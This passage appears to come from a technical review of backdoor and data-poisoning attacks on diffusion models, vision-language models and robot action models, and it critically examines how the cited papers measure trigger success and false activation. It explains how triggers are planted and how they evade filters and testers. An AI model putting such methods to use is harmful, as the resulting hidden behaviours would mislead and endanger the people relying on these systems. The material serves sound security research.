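$$\min_W\; \lVert W c_{\text{tr}} - W_0 c_{\text{ta}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W - W_0 \rVert^2 .$$

$W_0$ is the old matrix and $W$ the new one, while $c_{\text{tr}}$ and $c_{\text{ta}}$ are the encodings of the trigger and the target. The first term makes the new matrix respond to the trigger as the old one responded to the target. The second is meant to preserve clean output by keeping the weights near their old values.

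Small changes in weights do not guarantee that ordinary prompts are unaffected. Solving the equation for a single trigger shows how the response to any other piece of text, with encoding $c$, changes:

$$(W - W_0)\,c = \frac{c_{\text{tr}} \cdot c}{\lambda + \lVert c_{\text{tr}} \rVert^2}\; W_0\,(c_{\text{ta}} - c_{\text{tr}}).$$

The change in the response to a text is proportional to the overlap $c_{\text{tr}} \cdot c$ between that text and the trigger. Responses to text with no overlap stay the same, and all others move at least slightly towards or away from the target. Raising $\lambda$ reduces this side effect but also weakens the backdoor.

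Guo and colleagues make the related criticism that EvilEdit treats each concept as if the model stored it separately. If "cat" is the trigger and "zebra" the target, the edit replaces the animal but not what goes with it, so a prompt about a man feeding a cat can give an unnatural picture. They also say that the method damages ordinary pictures. Their attack competes with EvilEdit, so they had a reason to stress its faults, but the formula supports the general point about overlap.

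Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, edit the same matrices but use a meaning as the trigger instead of a word. Their attack, SemBD, responds to a scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, however the user describes it. It worked on all 100 paraphrases in their main test, none of which they had used to make the edit. The attacker again needs access to the weights. The preserving term keeps the model's response to fragments of the trigger sentence at its old value, which greatly reduced activation by incomplete descriptions. No term in the objective covers unrelated prompts, such as one about a bicycle.

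Among the older attacks in their comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5, EvilEdit succeeded on 100% of triggered prompts, Rickrolling the Artist on 98%, VillanDiffusion on 91% and BadT2I on 54%. For these attacks and SemBD, FID on clean prompts stayed between 23.8 and 24.8, against 24.5 for the original model, which suggests that average quality survived. The pictures still changed. The backdoored models' scores on LPIPS, a measure of the visible difference between two pictures, ranged from 0.18 for Rickrolling the Artist to 0.67 for VillanDiffusion, against 0 for the original model. Fine-tuning without a backdoor would also change the pictures, so the backdoor may account for only part of the difference.

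### Models with several text encoders

Stable Diffusion 1.5 has one text encoder, while Stable Diffusion 3 has three: CLIP-L, CLIP-G and the much larger T5-XXL. The extra encoders could make an attack harder, since any encoder left unaltered still passes on what the user asked for. Chen, Jeong and colleagues tested this by applying the encoder attack to every combination of the three to find the smallest set that worked as well as altering all of them.

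Which encoders the attack needed depended on what the trigger was supposed to do. Replacing the whole picture required all three, since the success rate was 70% with only the two CLIP encoders and 98% with T5-XXL added. CLIP-G alone was enough to replace one object with another, such as a dog with a cat. Changing the style, or what two people or animals were doing, required both CLIP encoders.

The researchers then froze the original weights and trained only small add-on matrices, known as low-rank adapters, in the encoders that mattered:

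| What the trigger changes | Encoders altered | Attack success rate | Trained weights, as a share of all encoder weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | All three | 99% | 0.20% |
| One object | CLIP-G | 99% | 0.11% |
| Style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 100% | 0.14% |
| Action | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 77% | 0.14% |

Retraining all 5.6 billion encoder weights did no better, with attack success rates of 98% for the whole picture, 100% for objects and styles, and 76% for actions. FID on clean prompts was 24.3 to 25.0 with the adapters, compared with 24.5 for the original model. The tests of attack success were fairly small, with 50 captions for the whole-picture and style attacks, so differences of a point or two between methods mean little.

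Extra encoders therefore protect against some backdoor targets but not others. Users often swap encoders individually, and one compromised CLIP-G is enough to replace an object. The 0.2% figure measures how much an attacker has to train, not how much of the model's behaviour changes. An adapter acts on every prompt that passes through its encoder, so the attacker still relies on the first term of the encoder objective to keep ordinary prompts unaffected.

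### Two triggers and modality collapse

An attacker might try to make accidental activation rarer by requiring two triggers, one in an image and one in the text. Suppose the image trigger appears by chance in 1 of every 1,000 images and the text trigger in 1 of every 10,000 prompts. If they occur independently, both will appear in 1 of every 10 million requests. Accidental activation will be that rare only if the trained model requires both triggers.

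Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, found that it may not. They fine-tuned InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits a picture according to a written instruction, on photographs of celebrities. They used three pairs of triggers: a white box with the made-up word "mignneko", eyeglasses with "anonymous", and a stop sign with "latte coffee". They chose a target picture for each pair.

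They poisoned the data in two ways, at rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Under "AND" poisoning, every poisoned example contained both triggers. Under "OR" poisoning, one group of examples contained only the image trigger, another only the text trigger, and a third both. Each group made up the stated percentage of the data, so an OR rate of 10% means that 30% of the data was poisoned.

To see which trigger did the work, the researchers ran each model with neither trigger, with each one alone and with both. They scored an output by its similarity to the target picture minus its similarity to the normal output. Writing $v$ for this score, $I$ for the image trigger and $T$ for the text trigger, the credit they gave the text trigger is

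$$\phi_T = \tfrac12\big[v(T) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(I,T) - v(I)\big].$$

This is the Shapley value from game theory, which here averages what the text trigger adds on its own and what it adds when the image trigger is already present. The image trigger's credit has the same form. Wang and colleagues also report how far the joint effect differs from the sum of the two separate effects, and from these figures one can work out what each trigger did alone. For AND poisoning at 5%, the results are:

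| Trigger pair | Image credit | Text credit | Rise in score, image trigger alone | Rise in score, text trigger alone | Rise in score, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White box, "mignneko" | 0.005 | 0.953 | 0.009 | 0.958 | 0.958 |
| Eyeglasses, "anonymous" | 0.106 | 0.891 | 0.216 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Stop sign, "latte coffee" | 0.005 | 1.003 | 0.010 | 1.008 | 1.008 |

The text trigger alone had essentially the same effect as the pair, even though every poisoned example contained both. The same calculation gives more than 99% of the joint effect in all nine AND settings and at least 92% in the nine OR settings. Wang and colleagues call this *modality collapse*, in which the backdoor comes to depend mostly on one kind of input.

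When the researchers trained on one trigger at a time, the image triggers succeeded in 61% to 78% of cases and the text triggers in 99.6%. The researchers suggest that the text trigger gives the network a stronger and more consistent training signal, so the network learns it first and gains little from learning the image trigger. They did not test this explanation directly.

In the example above, a backdoor that needs only its text trigger will activate accidentally in 1 of every 10,000 requests, 1,000 times as often as the attacker calculated. Ordinary users also write the phrases "Anonymous" and "latte coffee". The model would pass a test with both triggers and a test with neither, so the tester has to try each trigger separately to find the problem.

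The experiment doesn't rule out a backdoor that requires two triggers. The AND training data contained no examples in which one trigger appeared alone and the output was normal, so training never penalized the network for responding to a single trigger. The clean task was also unusually easy, because the model only had to return the photograph unchanged. A model trained on real edits, or on examples that pair a single trigger with a normal output, might behave differently.

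## Backdoors in vision-language models

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions, has a text encoder and an image encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the text encoder to encode prompts, and many vision-language models use the image encoder. A backdoor in the image encoder can therefore affect systems whose developers never saw the poisoned data.

### Contrastive encoders

CLIP's image encoder $\phi$ and text encoder $\psi$ each turn their input into a vector. The similarity $s(x, y)$ between a picture $x$ and a caption $y$ is the cosine of the angle between $\phi(x)$ and $\psi(y)$. Training takes a batch of $N$ picture-caption pairs and minimises

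$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s(x_i,y_i)/\kappa)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s(x_i,y_j)/\kappa)},$$

together with the same expression with pictures and captions exchanged. The constant $\kappa$ sets how heavily the loss penalises near misses. The loss falls when each picture is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, which is why people call the method contrastive. To classify a picture, the user compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and takes the closest.

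This training uses no class labels, but an attacker can supply false captions. Suppose the attacker pastes a small patch onto many unrelated pictures and gives each one a caption about basketball. The pictures have little else in common, so training can lower the loss on these pairs by moving any picture with the patch towards "basketball".

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, showed that 300 poisoned image-caption pairs in a dataset of 3 million (0.01%) were enough to make a model misclassify pictures that carried a trigger patch. About three were enough to make it misclassify one particular photograph without a trigger. Developers collect this kind of data from the web without checking each caption, and many unpoisoned captions fit their pictures badly, so a few hundred mismatched pairs would be hard to notice.

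The backdoor then passes to whatever uses the encoder. Write a larger system as $h(\phi(x))$, where $h$ is everything that comes after the image encoder. If the encoder gives a triggered picture $T(x)$ nearly the same vector as a real picture of basketball $x^*$, then

$$\phi(T(x)) \approx \phi(x^*) \quad\Rightarrow\quad h(\phi(T(x))) \approx h(\phi(x^*)),$$

provided $h$ does not react sharply to tiny differences. Training $h$ on clean data does not help much, because $h$ receives almost nothing that would distinguish the two pictures. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Skin*, note that developers typically freeze the image encoder when they build a VLM such as LLaVA-1.6, so its backdoor would remain intact. They credit an earlier attack, BadVision, with the first demonstration on image encoders that VLMs reuse.

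Every system built on the encoder also inherits any shift that the poisoned training caused in the vectors of ordinary pictures. The harm depends on $h$, since a shift too small to change a ten-way classification could still change a detail in a caption. Testing only the encoder therefore can't rule out such harm in every later system.

### Fixed, inserted and adapted answers

An image classifier can only return one of its labels, but a VLM can return any text, so an attacker has more target behaviours to choose from. The choice of target affects how clearly a tester can tell an activated backdoor from normal output.

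The simplest target output is a fixed sentence that replaces the whole answer, and any other answer counts as normal. A tester who knows the sentence can measure the false activation rate by counting how often it appears in answers to clean images.

Fixed answers are also fairly easy to detect without knowing the sentence. *Phantasia* (Tran and Nguyen, 2026) adapts a test from image classification that blends a suspect picture with five others, one at a time, and compares the answers. The answers change with the blend if the picture is clean, but stay much the same if it is triggered under a fixed-output attack. The test separated nearly all triggered pictures from clean ones for two earlier attacks.

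A second option is to insert a phrase into an otherwise correct answer. If $q$ is the user's question and $s$ is the normal answer, with $L$ words, the attacker wants

$$f(x,q)=s, \qquad f(G(x,t),q)=s_{1:i}\oplus s_{\text{payload}}\oplus s_{i+1:L},$$

where $\oplus$ joins pieces of text. FreqDoor, the attack by Prodhan and colleagues, has this form. The attacker has to preserve the entire answer apart from the payload, even when the trigger is present, so the quality of ordinary output matters on triggered images as well as clean ones. This is why Prodhan and colleagues removed the payload before scoring the captions.

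In principle, this gives testers a precise standard, because deleting the payload should leave the answer the model would have given for the clean image. But a trigger that alters the image can also change the rest of the caption, and a caption can score well while differing from the original. Testers can still easily count how often the payload appears in outputs for clean images, although Prodhan and colleagues left that rate blank.

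Inserted phrases often read oddly in context. Tran and Nguyen built a filter that deletes words when removing them makes a sentence much more probable according to a language model. The filter cut the success rate of TrojVLM, an attack that inserts a fixed phrase, from 98.2% to 1.8%, and that of VLOOD, a similar attack, from 93.2% to 2.9%.

Their own attack has no fixed text to delete. When the trigger is present, the model answers a question that the attacker chose in advance instead of the one the user asked:

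$$f(G(x,t),q)=f(x,q_t).$$

Here $q_t$ is the attacker's question. In the main experiments, a model asked to describe a picture would write an advertising slogan about it, and a model asked anything else would name the picture's most prominent colours. Tran and Nguyen give the more worrying example of a driving system that should identify the closest object but identifies the second closest. The answer is true of the scene and would be normal if the user had asked for it.

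The attacker in this case is a malicious model provider who controls training and the weights but doesn't have the users' data. The provider uses a second copy of the model as a teacher during training. The teacher learns to answer the attacker's question about triggered images, and the published model learns to give the same answers when it receives the user's question.

A language model judged that BLIP, one of the three VLMs in the study, followed the attacker's captioning objective on every triggered image and on none of the clean ones. The clean-image result directly measures false activation, which few of these papers do. However, the test set had only 1,000 samples, so the true rate of false activation could still be as high as about 0.3%.

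Tran and Nguyen also report an "attack success rate", but they use the term for how closely the output resembles a reference answer to the attacker's question, not for the share of attacks that succeed. BLIP scored 20.4% for captions on one dataset and 73.1% for questions on another. The lower figure doesn't mean that four in five attacks failed, because a good slogan can share few words with the reference.

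For questions about clean images, the same score was 1.9%. It may be above zero because some users asked about colour anyway, because the normal answer resembled the reference by chance, or because the backdoor activated. A similarity score doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and reading the answers might not either, because models without backdoors also sometimes answer the wrong question.

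The main results for Phantasia don't show how well it preserves clean performance, because they include no model without a backdoor. On the harder question-answering set, BLIP scored 34.5 with Phantasia and 30.8 to 33.6 with the four attacks that Tran and Nguyen adapted for comparison, so Phantasia may do less damage than those attacks.

Tran and Nguyen use faint Gaussian noise as the trigger, partly because real cameras produce noise in poor light or when the sensor warms up. They present this as an advantage, since naturally occurring inputs could activate the backdoor. But if ordinary camera noise does activate it, the backdoor isn't dormant in clean use, and people who take photographs at night would get wrong answers without any attacker. Tran and Nguyen didn't test photographs that were already noisy, so their experiments don't show whether this happens. Other attacks in their survey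 use triggers that are part of the scene, such as a physical object in BadVLMDriver or an object's colour in BadSem, where colour mismatches can also cause false activations.

### Poisoning with correct captions

An attacker who can only publish data has much less control than a model provider. *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studies such an attacker, who must also keep the original caption of every poisoned picture. The attacker does not know which model the victim will train, or how. The aim is to make the model describe people as dogs, so that it describes a triggered photograph of three people at dinner as three dogs sharing a meal.

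Correct captions remove the mismatch that would expose the poisoned pairs, but they also make the attack harder, as *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* showed in experiments on image classifiers. Guo and colleagues use a diffusion model to redraw the most important region of an ordinary picture. A person would still see the caption as correct, but an image encoder gives the redrawn picture features similar to those of a picture that contains the trigger. Training on the redrawn picture and its caption then links the trigger's features to the caption's words.

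Guo and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data and attacked four models:

| Model | Attack success rate, captions | Caption score, no attack | Caption score, backdoored | Question accuracy, no attack | Question accuracy, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 85.8% | 131.2 | 121.1 | 78.2% | 74.9% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 83.8% | 119.6 | 112.2 | 77.1% | 75.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 84.1% | 140.3 | 136.7 | 80.3% | 79.4% |
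| InstructBLIP-7B | 87.7% | 132.4 | 131.3 | 79.8% | 76.9% |

The caption score is CIDEr, which measures overlap with human-written captions and gives more weight to informative words. Success rates on question answering were similar, between 84% and 86%. Earlier methods that also left labels unchanged, most of them designed for image classifiers, had success rates of only 7% to 15% on captions.

Guo and colleagues count an attack as successful if the word "dog" appears in the output. A model without a backdoor would also meet this criterion if it correctly described a photograph of a person walking a dog. The weak results of the earlier methods suggest that this happens in at most about 7% of cases, so it can explain only a small part of the 84% to 88% success rate.

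The trigger is an *adversarial perturbation*, a faint pattern optimised to weaken the match between pictures and their captions even in a model without a backdoor. Some of the attack's strength could therefore come from the model's existing vulnerability to such patterns. The success rate on captions was 78% with a plain patch as the trigger and 74% with ordinary noise, so most of the effect comes from the poisoned training.

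Guo and colleagues' claim that the attack causes almost no loss of normal function holds for Qwen's question answering and InstructBLIP's captions, but LLaVA lost 10 points on captions and more than 3 percentage points on questions. Several of the attacks with false captions caused losses of the same size. Clean performance also fell as the poisoning rate rose, but a rate of 2% gave a success rate of only 60%, so the attacker faces the same trade-off as in *BadNets*.

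Some of the lost accuracy could come from the model describing people as dogs in photographs without the trigger. Counting the word "dog" in answers about untriggered photographs of people would have shown whether this happened, but Guo and colleagues report no false activation rate.

### A text trigger activated through an image

Wang, Yang and colleagues found that some backdoors planted with a written trigger also respond to images, although no poisoned example contained an image. A tester might reasonably assume that such backdoors can respond only to writing.

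The reason is in how most current VLMs combine their inputs. The image encoder divides a picture into patches and produces a vector for each. A small network called a projector converts these into vectors of the same length as the language model's *embeddings*, the vectors that stand for words. The language model then receives a single sequence,

$$(v_1,\dots,v_m,\;e(w_1),\dots,e(w_n)),$$

with $m$ vectors from the picture and $n$ from the prompt, and processes them all with the same self-attention layers.

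If the trigger is a word $w^*$, writing it in the prompt puts the vector $e(w^*)$ into the sequence. Wang and colleagues propose that the backdoor activates whenever this vector is present, wherever in the sequence it stands. An attacker could then alter a picture by a small amount $\delta$ so that, for some patch $i$,

$$v_i(x+\delta)=e(w^*).$$

The prompt would be completely ordinary, and the language model would still receive the trigger's vector.

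They prove that a suitable picture exists if the proposal is true and if the image encoder and projector are invertible, meaning that every vector comes from some picture. Real encoders aren't invertible, so experiments must test whether a language model responds to the trigger's vector in the picture's part of the sequence, and whether an actual picture can produce that vector.

They fine-tuned 13 VLMs from four families, LLaVA-1.6, InternVL-3, Qwen-VL and Gemma-3, on text alone, leaving the image encoders unchanged. They trained each model with every combination of four trigger types and four target behaviours, which gave 208 backdoored models. The target behaviours were refusing a harmless request, insulting the user, complying with a harmful request, and labelling every film review negative.

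For the first question, they replaced 10% of the picture's vectors with the trigger's, without editing the picture itself. The prompt was "Describe the image", and the pictures were photographs from COCO, a standard collection. The table gives the refusal rates for one type of trigger, along with those of Llama-3.2, a model of a different design tested for comparison.

| Model | No trigger | Trigger in the text | Trigger vectors in the picture's place |
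|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral 7B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna 7B | 1% | 100% | 2% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna 13B | 71.5% | 100% | 99.5% |
| InternVL-3 1B | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| InternVL-3 2B | 24.5% | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL-3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL-3 14B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2-VL 2B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2-VL 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL 3B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
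| Qwen-2.5-VL 7B | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2 11B | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Seven of the 13 models refused less than 10% of the time without the trigger. In five of those seven, the vectors had the full effect of the written trigger. A single vector made Gemma-3 4B refuse 99% of the time and LLaVA-1.6-Mistral 56%.

The proposal doesn't hold for every backdoor. With a different trigger, the written version still worked every time on LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, but the model never refused when the researchers replaced the picture's vectors, even at 40%. Wang and colleagues also say the method raises the success rate by up to 330%. That figure appears to come from a Gemma-3 4B backdoor for which the written trigger worked only 18.5% of the time and the vectors worked 80% of the time.

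Activating the backdoors with real pictures was much harder. Wang and colleagues took eight of the backdoored models and searched for small alterations to 100 photographs each that would do so, allowing 500 steps per photograph. The search succeeded on 100, 83, 48, 4 and 4 photographs for five of the models and on none for the other three. One of the two models with 4 successes was Gemma-3 4B, which always refused when it received the vectors directly. Its language model responded readily to the trigger's vector, but the search seldom found a picture that produced that vector.

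This attacker uses the trigger and the model's weights to compute each alteration. The result shows that inputs other than the training trigger can activate the backdoor, but it doesn't show that ordinary pictures do. Even a directed search usually failed on Gemma-3 4B, so an ordinary photograph is unlikely to produce the same vector by accident.

Whether only the trigger activates the backdoor in these models depends on what we call the trigger. If it is a written word, the altered pictures activate the backdoor without it, and a filter that looks for the word in prompts will miss them. If the trigger is the vector, the pictures contain it, so the backdoor still activates only when the trigger is present. But a tester who doesn't know the vector could not recognise such a picture.

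Llama-3.2 behaved differently because it keeps the image vectors out of the text sequence and accesses them through separate cross-attention layers. Inserting the trigger's vector among the image vectors had no effect in any of the eight trigger-target combinations that Wang and colleagues report. They suggest this design as a possible defence, but one model is weak evidence, and they note that an attacker could adapt.

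### Ordinary photographs that activated the backdoor

The table's first results column matters more for the dormancy assumption than the attack does. Three models refused every time and two others refused more than 70% of the time, even though no one had added a trigger to those inputs.

Wang and colleagues report results on COCO photographs for two target behaviours, refusals and insults, with four types of trigger each. Across the 13 models, they give the rate of the target behaviour on untriggered inputs for 102 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger. In 28 of them, the behaviour appeared on more than half of those inputs. One backdoored version of InternVL-3 2B responded to every untriggered photograph with an insult. The experiment did not include a model fine-tuned the same way without poisoned examples, but it is hard to think of anything besides the poisoning that would cause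 this.

The backdoors in the same models could look dormant in other tests. InternVL-3 14B refused 2% of untriggered prompts with no picture, 16% with an entirely black picture, and 100% with a COCO photograph and the new prompt. The fine-tuning data contained only text, so no example trained the model to answer normally when a picture was present. The backdoor stayed mostly inactive on inputs like the training data and activated on unfamiliar ones.

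Wang and colleagues excluded 26 of the 208 models from their analysis because the models either gave empty or non-English answers or always showed the target behaviour without a trigger. Excluding the second group makes sense for their question, because a trigger can't raise a rate that is already 100%, but it also removes the clearest failures of dormancy from the main results. An attacker who wanted people to adopt the model would probably notice if it always showed the behaviour, but might not notice a rate of a few per cent.

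### Models that generate text and images

Some newer models produce pictures as well as text with the same network. They represent a picture as a series of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, much like words, and generate text and picture tokens one at a time. Each token depends on all the earlier ones:

$$p(z_1,\dots,z_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(z_i \mid z_1,\dots,z_{i-1}).$$

A trigger in the prompt can influence everything the model generates after it. If the model writes a false description before it generates an image, that description also becomes part of the input for the image.

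*Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) presents a backdoor for models that generate both images and text, in which one trigger alters the two outputs so that they agree with each other. A user who makes the natural check of comparing the image with the text therefore won't detect the attack.

Success rates are also harder to measure when a backdoor targets both text and images. If the target behaviour appears in the text 90% of the time and in the picture 80% of the time, both could appear together in anywhere from 70% to 80% of cases, so a tester has to count the cases where both appear. For false activations, the tester has to count the cases where either output changes, because either change means the backdoor has failed to stay dormant. If each output has a false activation rate of 1%, between 1% and 2% of ordinary requests would be affected.

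## Backdoors in robots and other embodied systems

Many papers on robot backdoors attack OpenVLA, an openly available vision-language-action model. According to *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), each OpenVLA action consists of seven numbers: three change the gripper's position, three change its orientation, and one opens or closes it. OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 levels and predicts a level much as a language model predicts a word. An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from the starting position to success or timeout.

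Unlike a wrong caption, which leaves the photograph unchanged, a robot's wrong movement changes what its camera sees next. Sometimes the robot can recover by reaching again, but sometimes a single error, such as knocking a glass to the floor, ruins the task. The share of wrong outputs is therefore a poor guide to how many tasks a backdoor ruins.

### Dormancy over a whole episode

For a robot, the attacker usually wants normal behaviour up to the moment the trigger comes into view. *BEAT*, a paper on agents that use a VLM to see and plan, adds that the agent should then keep following the attacker's plan. Let $o_t$ be the picture, instruction and arm state at step $t$, and let $\tau$ be the first step at which the trigger is visible. The ideal backdoored policy chooses its actions from

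$$a_t \sim \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{clean}}(\cdot \mid o_t) & \text{if } t < \tau, \\ \pi_{\text{attack}}(\cdot \mid o_t) & \text{if } t \ge \tau. \end{cases}$$

If the trigger never appears, $\tau$ is infinite and the whole episode is normal.

The definition is demanding both with and without the trigger. Many robot models choose each action from the current observation alone, so a model may return to normal when the trigger leaves its view. The attack then persists only through its effects, such as an object that the arm has already dropped. For the backdoor to stay dormant, the model has to behave normally at every step, not just most of them.

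Suppose the backdoor activates by mistake at 0.1% of steps, independently, in episodes of 200 steps. The share of episodes with at least one false activation is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{200} \approx 18\%.$$

If about 18% of episodes contained a false activation and each one ruined the task, a robot that otherwise succeeded 95% of the time would succeed about 78% of the time, and a tester would notice. At a rate of 0.001% per step, only 0.2% of episodes would contain a false activation. Success would fall to 94.8%, a drop that a test of a few hundred episodes could not detect.

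In practice, steps aren't independent, because consecutive images look alike. If each false activation lasted 20 steps, the same 0.1% of steps would fall in only about 1% of episodes, though those episodes would be harder to recover. Some models also choose several actions at once (an *action chunk*). With chunks of eight, a 200-step episode has 25 decisions, and an error rate of 0.1% per decision would affect about 2.5% of episodes. A robot's false activation rate therefore needs a unit: per step, per decision or per episode.

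### What the attacker wants the robot to do

*TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors while a robot is running, compares three attacks on the same simulated task, putting a can of alphabet soup and some tomato sauce in a basket. Under BadVLA, the arm moves away from the objects. Under GoBA, it picks up and carries a "toxic box" instead. Under DropVLA, it approaches the right object, but the gripper opens and interrupts the task.

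The task comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that most of these papers use. Its four standard suites have ten tasks each. LIBERO-Spatial varies the layout, LIBERO-Object the objects and LIBERO-Goal the goals. LIBERO-10, also called LIBERO-Long, has more varied and difficult tasks.

The attack in *BadVLA* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) aims only to make the robot fail at its task. The paper assumes an attacker who controls training, for example because the customer has outsourced it. The attacker first trains the vision part of the model to represent triggered images very differently from ordinary ones, then trains the rest on clean data. The later layers are never trained on the triggered representation, so when the trigger is present the arm starts normally and gradually goes off course. In the paper's tests, ordinary poisoning with random actions as labels did much worse, leaving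 a model that failed every task even without the trigger.

Li and colleagues designed BackdoorVLA to make a robot carry out a particular long sequence of actions. The attack poisons demonstrations with two triggers, a popcorn container in the scene and a made-up "magic" marker in the instruction. In simulation, the target sequence comes from the same benchmark, and an episode counts as a success only if the robot reproduces that sequence. This is much harder than causing a failure, because the arm has to complete the task the attacker chose.

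*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents GoBA, an attack with a specified goal in which the attacker adds physical objects to the scenes in the training data. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), this attacker doesn't need access to the model's parameters when the robot is in use. A summary by Failure First puts GoBA's success rate at 97%, but that figure is second-hand and deserves less weight than the measurements below.

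In *DropVLA* (2025), whose first version was called TabVLA, Xu, Li and colleagues used a backdoor to control a single action. They fine-tuned OpenVLA so that the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds of the trigger's appearance, and they showed the trigger just after the robot had lifted an object, when opening the gripper would drop it. Opening the gripper is part of many tasks, so the attacker does not have to choose a new target for each one. Altering 0.31% of the 432 training demonstrations, or one or two of them, was enough when the trigger was a red circle in the corner of the image.

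*SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) makes a robot arm go slightly off course by exploiting two design choices. The robot carries out a chunk of actions without using a new picture to correct itself, and each action is a change from the previous position, so small errors add up. An error of 2 mm in each of eight actions would put the gripper 16 mm off before the model could respond to another picture. That can make a grasp miss, but a robot with room to correct itself might still finish the task, and then the success rate would not show the error.

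### Attack success and ordinary failure

When an attacker only wants the robot to fail in any way, a robot that ignores the trigger still has an attack success rate above zero, because it fails some tasks anyway. *AttackVLA* calculates attack success for this goal as one minus the robot's success rate. After Li and colleagues trained the robot model SpatialVLA with versions of their backdoor, it completed only 14% to 23% of LIBERO-10 episodes without a trigger. Such a model could ignore a failure trigger and still have an attack success rate of about 80%.

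This probably explains why, in the same paper, an adversarial attack called UADA scored between 16% and 34% against SpatialVLA on the three easier suites but 83% on LIBERO-10. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary failures make these scores hard to interpret.

A better measure compares success with and without the trigger in the same backdoored model:

$$1 - \frac{\text{success rate with trigger}}{\text{success rate without trigger}}.$$

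If triggered and clean episodes are equally difficult, this estimates the share of otherwise successful episodes that the trigger spoils.

Comparing failure rates with and without the trigger changes some results completely. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the arm's starting pose as the trigger and any failure as the target. On LIBERO-Long, a backdoored ACT model failed 51.7% of the time without the trigger and 45.7% of the time with it. The paper reports the 45.7% as attack success, although the robot did slightly better with the trigger than without it. A second model, DP, also failed less often with the trigger (43.2%) than without it (53.9%). Neither result is evidence of a working backdoor. The same attack was clearly effective on a physical arm, where failure was rare without the trigger.

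*BadVLA* uses a different correction. It compares the backdoored model's success rate under the trigger with that of an unattacked model facing the same trigger, then multiplies the result by the share of clean performance that the backdoored model retains. On one simulated task with a Coke can, triggered success fell to zero and clean success fell from 80% to 70%, so the reported attack success was 70 / 80, or 87.5%. It makes sense to lower the score when the attack damages clean performance, but the score no longer gives the share of triggered episodes that failed.

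The next table also includes *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026). The attack targets π0, which produces a smooth chunk of movements by gradually transforming random noise, rather like a diffusion model making a picture. Its row is for a version that adds a small error to the robot's movements whenever the robot sees an inverted cup. A dash means the paper's main text gives no figure.

| Attack | Target | Model and setting | Test episodes | Clean success | Attack success |
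|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | Any failure | OpenVLA, LIBERO | – | 93–100% | 92–100% |
| BackdoorVLA | Chosen sequence | OpenVLA, LIBERO | – | 88% | 75% |
| BackdoorVLA | Chosen sequence | SpatialVLA, LIBERO | – | 61% | 52% |
| BackdoorVLA | Chosen sequence | π0-fast, LIBERO | – | 76% | 48% |
| BackdoorVLA | Chosen sequence | π0-fast, Franka arm | 200 | 60% | 50% |
| DropVLA, red circle | Open gripper | OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 200 in each of 3 runs | 98.5–99.2% of the clean model's | 98.7–99.8% |
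| DropVLA, blue cube | Open gripper | π0-fast, Franka arm | 200 | – | 20% |
| FlowHijack, inverted cup | Any failure | π0, LIBERO | – | 83–99% | 64–100% |
| State Backdoor | Any failure | Five models, SO-101 arm | 100 per task | 79–97% | 90–98% |

The success rates in *BadVLA*'s main results are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests about 60 episodes per suite. Guo and colleagues report 100 trials per task, but many of their percentages have a decimal place, which 100 yes-or-no trials cannot produce. Li and colleagues give the simulated average for π0-fast as 48% in one place and 43% in another. Small differences between rows therefore mean little, even before accounting for sampling error.

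The clean-success column also mixes two measures. DropVLA's figure is relative to an unattacked model, while the others are plain success rates. BackdoorVLA's 61% on SpatialVLA could mean that the attack damaged the model or that SpatialVLA was already poor at these tasks. FlowHijack reports that π0 succeeded on 85% to 99% of episodes before the attack, and in the version in the table no suite lost more than 2.4 points.

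### How often a robot would meet the trigger

A pixel patch or coloured circle that exists only in the camera image should almost never appear by accident, since somebody has to alter the image. When Xu, Li and colleagues removed the circle, the gripper never opened early in 200 episodes for a model trained on the circle alone. For a model trained on both the circle and the word "carefully", the gripper opened early in 1% of episodes that had the word but no circle. These tests are unusual in this literature because they measure the target behaviour directly, but they cover only a short period after the robot has lifted an object, so they don't give a false activation rate for the whole episode.

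Household objects, by contrast, could often appear in clean use. The BadVLA attack worked with a red mug, which a robot in a home kitchen might see every morning. If a red mug were visible in 5% of tasks, a backdoor that always responded to it would spoil nearly 5% of tasks with no attacker present. *BadVLA* warns that common objects may act as triggers by accident, but doesn't measure how often. Li and colleagues also don't estimate how often a popcorn container or a blue cube would be in view.

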